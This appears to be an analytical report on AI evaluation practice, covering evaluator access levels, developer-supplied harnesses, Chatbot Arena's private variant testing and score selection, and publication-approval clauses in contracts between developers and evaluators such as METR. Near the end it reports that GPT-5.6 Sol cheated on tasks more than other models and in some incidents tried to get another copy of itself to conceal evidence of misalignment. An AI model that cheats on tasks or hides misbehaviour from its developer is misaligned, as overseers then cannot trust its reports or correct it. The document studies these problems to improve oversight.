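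Many papers also do not name the exact model tested. In 810 papers from 2025, the best model tested appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5 even though the product has run on many different models. Readers of these papers cannot tell whether the model tested was obsolete or recent.

Gringras and Salahshoor name cost, access and slow publication as possible causes but did not measure them, so the study doesn't show that commercial pressure pushes researchers towards old models. A researcher may also have a good reason to test a cheap model, such as a hospital's plan to use it.

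Their remedy is a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Researchers are asked to report the exact model version, the provider and type of access, the dates of testing, and settings such as whether the model could reason at length before answering. Item 4, which matters most here, covers which tier of a model family they tested, such as the full model or a cheaper "mini" version, and why. The reason could be that they could not afford the larger model.

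But item 4 is not one of the three items that the paper recommends journals require: the model version, the level of capability the authors claim to measure, and the reasoning setting. A paper could meet that minimum without explaining its choice of model. The checklist also doesn't cover models that were considered and left out, so an evaluator using it should add a list of the models it considered.

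### Short-term access

Free credits help researchers who cannot pay for access, but the credits run out. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, and the published terms of the access programmes those projects used. No programme offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic tied access to a single project and required a new application for the next one. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish.

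The IrokoBench project depended on five short-term sources for its tests in 17 African languages. Uhura tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI. A team that relies on such access may publish one set of results and then be unable to repeat the test when the next model comes out. Its report should state when access ends and whether the team has any right to renew it.

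Three researchers read the documents for each project and judged who controlled the design of the test, who controlled the computers and model access, and how independent the African participants were. Participants who controlled only the design never rated above "partial" independence. In the two projects rated "high", they controlled both. The paper acknowledges that this finding is partly true by definition, because its idea of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. The coding rules also make this result more likely, since they treat a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's credits as only partly under it. With twelve projects, the study describes a pattern but doesn't estimate how common it is.

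Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government institutes, recording what each of ten members did in the tests it joined. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and related threats for the third test, but Singapore ran them. The reports do not record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the tests. National income cannot fully explain this, since Canada is rich, and either country may have preferred its role. A joint report's list of members can therefore mislead readers about how many institutes saw the models' behaviour first-hand. A sentence such as "Singapore ran all the tests, and Kenya received the outputs" would prevent this.

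### Three levels of access

Evaluators with different access to the same model can have very different chances of finding a problem. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define exactly what that means. To make the term concrete, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

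| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sending requests and reading answers and raw reasoning; versions from during training; a version without refusals; control over safety filters | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each possible next token; the filters' responses | Viewing and changing the model's internal calculations; full access to the filters |
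| Information | Topics in the training data; the standing instructions given to the model; details of safeguards; statements about the developer's own test results | Settings used when the model runs; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | The make-up of the training data; full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

The model row matters because the level of access affects what an evaluator can find. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with AL1 access who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with AL2 access can read the probability of that word directly. Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer, because an evaluator could use the same probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

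Extra access of one kind cannot always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with three days will not get through a thousand pages of internal test reports. A flaw deliberately hidden in a model may be very hard to find by asking it ordinary questions, even for an evaluator who knows what was in the training data.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because METR's published report, which needed OpenAI's approval, lists what OpenAI provided. The table compares METR's account with AL1.

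| What AL1 includes | What METR reported receiving |
|---|---|
| Ability to send requests to the model | Yes, including to the final version |
| Raw reasoning | Yes |
| A version without refusals, and control over safety filters | A "railfree" version, a term the list does not define |
| Versions from during training | None listed |
| Training topics, standing instructions and details of safeguards | None listed |
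| Statements about the developer's own test results | Some benchmark scores, reports of internal incidents and answers to a questionnaire |
| At least 20 business days | No length given |

METR clearly had part of AL1, but readers cannot confirm that it had all of it. The largest gap is that METR's list does not say how long access lasted. METR may have received more than it listed, especially through the questionnaire, which covered key claims from its earlier risk report. Nothing on the list matches what AL2 adds to model access.

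METR also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is closest to an item in AL3, the design of the software around a model. An evaluator can thus have something from the highest level while lacking parts of the lowest, so a report should describe the model access, information and time separately instead of giving only a level. Charnock and colleagues' label for AL1, "minimal information", is also slightly misleading, because AL1 includes how well the safety filters perform and how they work, which they class elsewhere as substantial.

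These details affect how far readers can rely on METR's conclusion. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So part of the evidence in an outside evaluation came from the developer, and readers know this only because METR reported it.

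The terms of access to model versions with weaker safeguards may change. After incidents during outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards. An evaluator that is refused such a version should record the refusal, just as it would if refused a whole model.

### Test setups that developers supply

A model that uses computers needs a harness, which is software that passes it instructions, gives it tools and keeps track of its work. In May 2026 OpenAI asked outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, the harness many customers use.

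OpenAI has good technical reasons for this. A weak harness can make a capable model look incapable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. More computing can also improve results. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may wrongly reassure the public if it uses a poor setup.

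The request also gives OpenAI a say in how others test its products. This matters most when evaluators compare companies. OpenAI suggests that an open-source harness such as Codex could be the shared setup for comparing coding agents. But a developer can train its models to work well with its own harness, and rivals' models may do worse in it for that reason alone. OpenAI also accepts that evaluators may choose several harnesses in advance, and it praises METR for using the same few across the models it compares.

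A harness can also change how a model behaves. METR believes that the instructions in its harness and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI leaves open how evaluators should choose a harness when they are looking for bad behaviour rather than ability. If a developer's harness discouraged cheating, an evaluator that used only that harness would report that the model was more honest than it is in other harnesses. That result might be accurate only for customers who use the same harness.

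The best protection is to run the test with both the developer's setup and an independent one, and to publish both results. A report might say, "OpenAI asked us to include a Codex baseline. The model completed 14 of 20 tasks in Codex and 9 in our own harness." The numbers are invented, but a reader given only one of them would have a quite different impression of the model. An evaluator that can run only one setup should name the harness and its version, state who supplied it, and report any advice from the developer that it followed.

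### Rivals and governments as evaluators

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its outer safeguards so the other could finish its tests.

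Rivals have the skill and money to test each other's models, and a reason to look hard for faults. But they also have a reason to hold back, because each needs the other's permission to test again. The published findings were not simply self-serving. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

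The choice of models limited what the public learned. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, and by the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. Each company also used its own tests, which it may already have used to improve its models. A full record would state who proposed each model, whether either company refused one, and what the two had agreed about publication.

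Access between rivals can also end suddenly. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI run benchmarks and safety tests. Anthropic could choose whether to grant that exception, so an evaluator that competes with the developer should state whether it relies on one.

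Governments can have competitive interests too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The Trump administration had told the department in its AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, including for signs of Chinese Communist Party views and censorship. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models performed worse and were less secure. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

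CAISI openly explained why it chose DeepSeek, and the instruction to do so was public. All four American models in the comparison came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with none from Google, Meta or xAI. The results therefore support a claim about DeepSeek and those two companies more strongly than one about Chinese and American AI in general. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had also given CAISI access to their safeguards for testing, so both American companies in the comparison already worked with the evaluator.

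None of this makes the 94% figure wrong. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other evaluators can repeat the test and add the American models that CAISI left out. CAISI could have helped readers by explaining how it chose the four and whether it considered any American model with weaker safeguards.

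## Reporting every version tested, including withdrawn scores

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only one score. Readers cannot tell whether that score is typical or the best of a large batch unless they know how many versions the developer tested. The most thoroughly studied case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by ordinary users' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023. Its operator, previously known as LMSYS and LMArena, is now a company called Arena.

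### From votes to scores

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor to its site types a request and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor chooses the better answer or declares a tie before learning the models' names.

Simple win rates would be unfair, because a model could win often by facing weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of paired contests into ratings and that Arena's *FAQ* likens to Elo. On an Elo-style scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

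P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half their battles against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64%. The ratings also predict results for models that were never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

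Each rating is an estimate with a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The method assumes that the recorded battles are a fair sample of how each model performs. A developer that tests several versions and publishes only the best score breaks that assumption.

### Private variants and unequal access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combines records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The operator's public data left out private tests, so the researchers wrote a program to find them. It collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. In each battle, the program asked the anonymous models who had made them, then voted for a tie to avoid swaying the rankings.

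The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March alone, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found another 16 Meta variants on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 variants on the main leaderboard, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The researchers published their attributions and invited developers to correct them. The survey took place shortly before a major Meta release, so it doesn't show that Meta tests more variants than its rivals in an ordinary month.

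Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than they expected.

The researchers found that some models appeared much more often than others. A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles that it takes part in. The highest daily rate for any one model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These are peaks, so they probably exaggerate the usual gap. The researchers estimated that, over a longer period, OpenAI received 20.4% of all battle data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published ("open") weights together received 29.7%.

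More battles make a model's score more precise, and they also show its developer what users ask. A developer that runs its own model sees every request sent to it, while one whose model runs on another company's computers could ask the operator for only 20% of the data involving that model. Testing private variants brings in even more requests.

To find out whether this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Chatbot Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o compared their answers to 500 difficult requests from Arena users with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy with none. The data therefore improved answers to the kind of request that Arena users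 send, but not the model's general knowledge.

The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operator's public code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the rankings because users' requests change over time. The share of non-English requests rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that left early may have a rating based mostly on English requests.

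### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each variant's score is its true rating plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s.

Let F(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The largest of the N errors is below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. Singh and colleagues prove that the best score exceeds an ordinary score, on average, by the area between these two curves:

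Average excess = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The excess is positive whenever there are at least two variants and the scores vary. If the errors are normally distributed, the excess equals s times a number that depends only on N. The table shows the excess when s is 10 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess | Points if s = 10 | Win rate the score implies against an equally good rival |
|---|---|---|---|
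| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 8.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 | 52% |
| 27 | 2.0s | 20 | 53% |

A 20-point gain corresponds to a 53% win rate, which is a small advantage for a user, but it is as large as some leads that developers have boasted about. The first few variants matter most. Going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, and the next 17 add only five.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, s was about 11 and a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable, but a developer could still have published the 1069 and withdrawn the 1052.

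They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The margins of error barely overlap, so the gap probably reflects some real difference as well as luck. The experiment shows that a second attempt can help, but two pairs of models are too few to measure how much it usually helps.

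### When choosing the best version is a real improvement

The calculation above attributes the whole excess to luck, which is wrong if the variants differ in quality. The Decoder reported the objection that it is unrealistic to assume the variants are equally good, because versions of a model often vary in ability.

Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is still 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. The best of them will be about 34 points above the group's average. On average, 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%, of that lead is real. The developer has found a version about 27 points better than its typical variant, and luck has added only about seven points to its score.

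This explains why estimates of the advantage vary so much. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A gain that large requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the error in their real experiment. Much of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between the variants. A summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which would require an even wider spread and doesn't match the main text.

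The calculation also gives too high a figure if the errors are correlated, for example because the same unusual group of users voted on every variant. New votes also reduce the excess. If a score based on 1,000 votes is 20 points too high by luck, adding another 1,000 votes will reduce the error to about 10 points. But launch announcements and news reports may already have used the original score.

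Even a real improvement in score shows only that a model has become better at winning votes. Singh and colleagues warn that developers may learn to suit the leaderboard's users without making better models. The public also benefits from a developer's choice of version only if the developer releases the one that earned the score.

### Llama 4: a score for a different model

When Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, it advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put the model in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not from the version that people could download.

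Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version came in 32nd when the operator added it. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

The 27 private variants and the experimental Maverick raise related problems that need different disclosures. Readers could have counted the attempts before the 1417 score if all the withdrawn scores had been published. But they would still have needed a statement of whether the tested and released versions were identical, because they could not download the model that earned that score.

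### The operator's reply

Arena published a reply disputing six claims in the study. Singh and colleagues have since revised the paper, and some of the disagreements are now smaller.

The operator objected that the simulation of this advantage used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect then shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. This figure is consistent with the formula above, which gives 11 points for 50 equally good variants if s is about five. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much variants differ, which only developers' private scores could settle. The operator also argued, correctly, that it is good to help developers find their best model, but that is no reason to keep readers from knowing how many models a developer tried.

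The operator replied that the identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error and that the study had left these margins out. The revised paper includes them. The overlap means that the voting system worked normally, which is consistent with the paper's point that a developer can benefit from normal variation by picking the higher score.

The operator rejected the claim that it had an "unstated policy" on private testing, saying it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. LMSYS (2024) includes a section on evaluating such models. But in its reply the operator promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. The revised paper still describes the practice as not officially stated.

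The operator also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Sara Hooker, one of the study's authors, told TechCrunch that only a handful of companies had learned that private testing was available, which would have kept other developers from using it. The absence of academic laboratories from the survey fits Hooker's account, though they may have had no variants to test.

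The dispute over open models' share of the leaderboard was largely about definitions. The operator objected to a figure of 8.8%, which excluded open-weight models such as Llama, and put the share at 40.9%. The revised paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to the operator's number.

Finally, the operator objected to the claim that Arena data could improve performance by 112%, the relative increase from a 23.5% to a 49.9% win rate. The experiment used a fixed set of 500 requests and an AI judge instead of live voters. Singh and colleagues kept the figure and pointed out that results on this set have a 98.6% correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena. The operator's objection is sound, because a high correlation means only that the two tests put models in nearly the same order. A model trained for one could still improve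 by a different amount on the other.

Singh and colleagues have kept their main conclusions. In their slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, they still listed private testing and "handpicking scores" as their first finding.

### What the leaderboard's rules now require

The table compares the study's five main recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of October 2026.

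| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results of unreleased variants only to the developer, which may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several variants, within the limits of Arena's systems |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | None |
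| Show models more often when their ratings are most uncertain | Released models typically have equal chances, with unspecified adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has therefore accepted the recommendation to list retired models, but not the recommendations on withdrawn scores and on limiting how many variants a developer can test. A developer could still test 27 variants and publish one score without breaking the rules. The developer has less freedom once a model is public, because Arena will not pause or stop a test of a released model and publishes the score when the test ends.

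Other rules address luck and the Llama 4 problem. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena said it would do this only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and would require 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model with pre-release votes but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough. It also doesn't specify whether the pre-release votes still count, which determines how much of the excess remains.

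Developers can have a score listed at launch if they first offer the model to the public through Arena's site. They must then confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule would have applied to Maverick if Meta had used that route.

The rule on sampling has become harder to check. An earlier version of the rule, from LMArena, gave the ten top-rated models a sampling weight of three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, mentioned increased sampling for new and leading models without giving a weight. The October rules mention only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Arena says its calculations correct for unequal sampling, which keeps the scores unbiased. The correction doesn't change how much data each developer receives.

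### Who pays the operator

Donations and grants initially funded the leaderboard. The donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Kaggle, Google's data science platform (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so Google helped fund a ranking that included its own models.

In September 2025 LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations. According to LMArena, the customers are AI developers and other businesses, which receive detailed analysis of users' votes, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. The research firm Sacra reports that developers can use the service to test models before release.

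Arena's business has grown quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026 (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). Customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Khosla Ventures, which co-led the investment, was also an early investor in OpenAI.

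Arena earns money from developers whose models it ranks, as do some of the companies that sell training data. Payment by use adds a more specific conflict of interest. If developers pay for each private test, Arena earns more from one that tests 27 variants than from one that tests three, and limiting variants would reduce its income. Arena does not state in its rules whether developers pay for every private test.

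The operator has promised to evaluate all released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". *The Leaderboard Illusion* cannot show whether the operator has kept this promise, because its data end in April 2025, five months before the paid service began. Outsiders could check part of the promise by comparing the sampling rates of customers' models and other models, but they would need to know who the customers are.

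### What a leaderboard should publish

A leaderboard could publish a short record beside each score. The examples below are invented and describe a single model.

| Field | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variants tested | The number tested before release, on every leaderboard the operator runs | "The developer tested nine variants." |
| Scores withdrawn | Each unpublished score, with its margin of error and number of votes, and any test that ended early | "Seven other variants scored between 1371 and 1408. The developer withdrew one after 400 votes." |
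| Dates and versions | When each test began and ended, the release date, and whether the tested and released versions are identical | "We tested this version from May 4 to 18. The developer released it unchanged on June 1." |
| Fresh score | The score from votes cast after release, kept separate from earlier votes | "The model scored 1412 before release and 1399 on 3,000 votes since." |
| Sampling rates | The model's average share of battles, and the figure for a typical model | "The model appeared in 6% of battles in June. The median was 1%." |
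| Paying customers | Whether the developer pays the operator, for what, and roughly how much | "The developer paid us between $1 million and $2 million this year, including for these nine tests." |

A reader could see from this record that 1412 was the best score from eight completed tests and that it fell by 13 points when new users voted. The fresh score is the best correction for luck because it remains fair however many variants the developer tried. The number of variants is still useful because it indicates how much data the developer collected and how hard the developer may have worked to suit this leaderboard.

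Developers may object that publishing withdrawn scores would reveal unreleased products. The operator can avoid most of this disclosure by publishing the scores on the day of release and leaving out the variants' code names. If a developer abandons a project, the operator could publish the scores after a fixed delay. The operator should also record each test when it begins, as drug trial registries do, so that a disappointing variant cannot be left out of the count.

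Singh and colleagues also recommend that developers disclose how many private variants they tested before a launch. A developer already knows this number and can publish it without waiting for the leaderboard to change its rules. One sentence in the launch announcement would be enough: "We tested nine variants on Chatbot Arena and released the one with the highest score."

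## Stating who can approve or block publication

A developer can keep its own test scores private, and a right to approve publication lets it keep an outside evaluator's results private too. The contract's publication clause sets out what the evaluator may publish and who must agree first.

OpenAI published illustrative contract excerpts on November 19, 2025. They seem to come from more than one contract, since two call the evaluator the "Supplier" and the third calls it the "Receiving Party". A particular evaluator's terms may therefore differ from the published ones.

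### Four terms in OpenAI's contracts

The evaluator may use its results for research, academic publication and education, as long as the use is not commercial. A university team could publish a paper and teach from it. A company that sells testing services would be less sure that its use is allowed, because the excerpts don't define "commercial" and a free report can attract customers.

The evaluator must also submit its text to OpenAI and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". Under this wording, OpenAI can refuse without giving a reason, and the evaluator cannot publish if OpenAI never replies. The word "disclosure" extends the rule to unpublished communication, such as a private briefing for another evaluator. OpenAI says in the accompanying post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its review to those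 two grounds.

Outputs of unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information, as does anything the evaluator discovers by using those models. The evaluator can publish this information only with written permission. A model, including any individual version or snapshot, is unreleased if it is not publicly available on the proposed publication date. A test result can therefore stop being confidential under this definition when the model launches, but results from a version that is never released remain confidential. METR tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. If METR's contract used this definition and OpenAI never released the railfree version, its outputs would remain confidential after the final version's release, even if they showed dangerous abilities that safeguards normally hide.

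Finally, the terms of the agreement are confidential. The sentence "OpenAI had to approve this report" discloses one of those terms, so an evaluator may need OpenAI's permission to include it. Without permission, the evaluator would have to leave it out, and the report would look the same as one nobody could have blocked. Readers would not know to ask about the other three terms.

OpenAI has reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts. Information stops being confidential once it becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, so an evaluator can presumably quote the published wording. But the evaluator still might not be allowed to confirm that its own contract contains the same words.

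The third excerpt allows more disclosure. Confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets, and an evaluator can publish non-commercial research based on models that are already publicly available. The evaluator can also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpt has no exception for voluntarily warning a government agency. Two years is also a long time to delay a warning, since newer models may have replaced the one it concerns.

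### Why developers want to see a report first

An evaluator with deep access learns things that could cause harm if made public. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. A report that explains exactly how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the weakness, and a rival could copy a published training method.

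Review can also lead to better access. OpenAI has given some assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and direct access to models' reasoning. It would have less reason to do so if assessors could publish whatever they saw. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

Developers can also correct mistakes. In November 2025, METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was using. METR based its report on tests it ran after the warning, except for results it clearly labelled as coming from an early version. An evaluator with no contact at the developer might have published the earlier results without knowing about the possible bug.

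But that warning did not depend on OpenAI having the power to stop the report. Accuracy is a good reason to let a developer comment on a draft, but a weaker reason to let it refuse approval, because the developer can publish a reply if the evaluator won't correct an error. Secrecy is a better reason to let a developer remove a passage before publication, because a reply cannot make a leaked trade secret private again.

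### Confidentiality checks and power over conclusions

In a confidentiality check, the developer reviews a draft for secrets and asks the evaluator to remove them. A developer with power over the conclusions can also block a report because it disagrees with the evaluator's judgment.

Suppose a draft says, "The developer trained the model on 40,000 chips. The model wrote working attack code in 12 of 20 attempts. We think the developer should delay its release." A confidentiality check might remove the number of chips. A developer with power over conclusions could remove the recommendation to delay.

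The middle sentence is the main finding, but it also describes the outputs of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's excerpts define such outputs as confidential. A reviewer who looked only for confidential information could still delete the sentence, leaving the recommendation with no published evidence behind it. A confidentiality check therefore gives a developer more power when the contract defines "confidential" more broadly.

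For example, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to both Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The EconoTimes article adds that Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and that Anthropic decides what belongs in them. Anthropic can therefore remove evidence for a finding if it judges that the evidence fits a category, so Boero's headline, which says the company will be unable to silence the evaluators, is too strong.

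A few weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described a broader power, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That description doesn't mention categories. The two accounts may concern different agreements. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

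Anthropic seems to have left METR's judgments alone. The same redaction terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagreed with the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is better evidence of METR's freedom than a favourable review would be, because Anthropic had a reason to want the disagreement left out.

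### How METR has described its terms since 2023

METR's public statements about its contracts go back to its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which its list of reports places under March 2023. When some people later mistook those tests for audits, METR replied that they were informal pilots or research collaborations and did not provide meaningful oversight. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect release decisions.

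METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not train the model further and never had the final version. Even an unrestricted right to publish would therefore not have made their testing an audit.

By August 2025, when it published its evaluation of GPT-5, METR was including a "note on independence" that told readers about OpenAI's review. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, afterwards listed in an online comment what METR had redacted:

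- further details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1, six days before the public report

Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. The first item matters most because METR had relied on the checklist, a set of questions for OpenAI. METR said the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers could see from Sato's list what kind of evidence was missing, but they could not judge for themselves how strong it was.

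METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared on the same day as OpenAI's contract excerpts. In a note on independence, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post". In a footnote, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and would not involve approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

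One of the report's forecasts shows how much that legal right could cover. METR estimated that for the next six months, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled person over 20 hours. The forecast assumed that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models for 60 days before releasing one. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information about this gap, which made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. METR published the limit without the information. If the information had shown a much longer gap, METR would have had reason to raise the limit, and OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing the new estimate.

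The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has almost the same note and footnote, with one small change to what METR can publish without permission. In November, METR could publish the parts that depended only on "access" that was now public. The June report replaces "access" with "information". METR may have meant the same thing both times, but the two could differ in practice. Once a model is on sale, anyone has access to it, but the results of an evaluator's private tests may not yet be public information. An evaluator should settle in its contract which of the two it has agreed to.

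The table applies METR's account of OpenAI's legal right to three findings about GPT-5.6 Sol.

| METR's finding | Evidence behind it | Could OpenAI have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software | METR's own tests | Probably not, if the evidence came from a version that the public could use |
| The model's software and research abilities are not far beyond the best available | The long-term trend in AI progress, and benchmark scores from OpenAI | Yes, as far as it depended on scores that were not public |
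| It is reassuring that OpenAI caught the model's bad behaviour, because it would probably catch worse | METR's observations, and incidents inside OpenAI that the company shared | Yes, as far as it depended on incidents that were not public |

The last finding is favourable to OpenAI, but another evaluator could have read the same evidence differently. In some of the incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developer intended). METR warned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to hide it. OpenAI would have had the same legal right to block a more alarming conclusion. Readers should therefore give less weight to the absence of such a conclusion than they would if METR had been free to publish one, though this doesn't make METR's judgment wrong.

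METR's statements are good evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding in all three evaluations, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. All three reports reached broadly reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had little reason to use its legal right, although it did let METR publish the finding about cheating. An informal understanding is also hard to enforce and may not survive a change of staff at either organisation.

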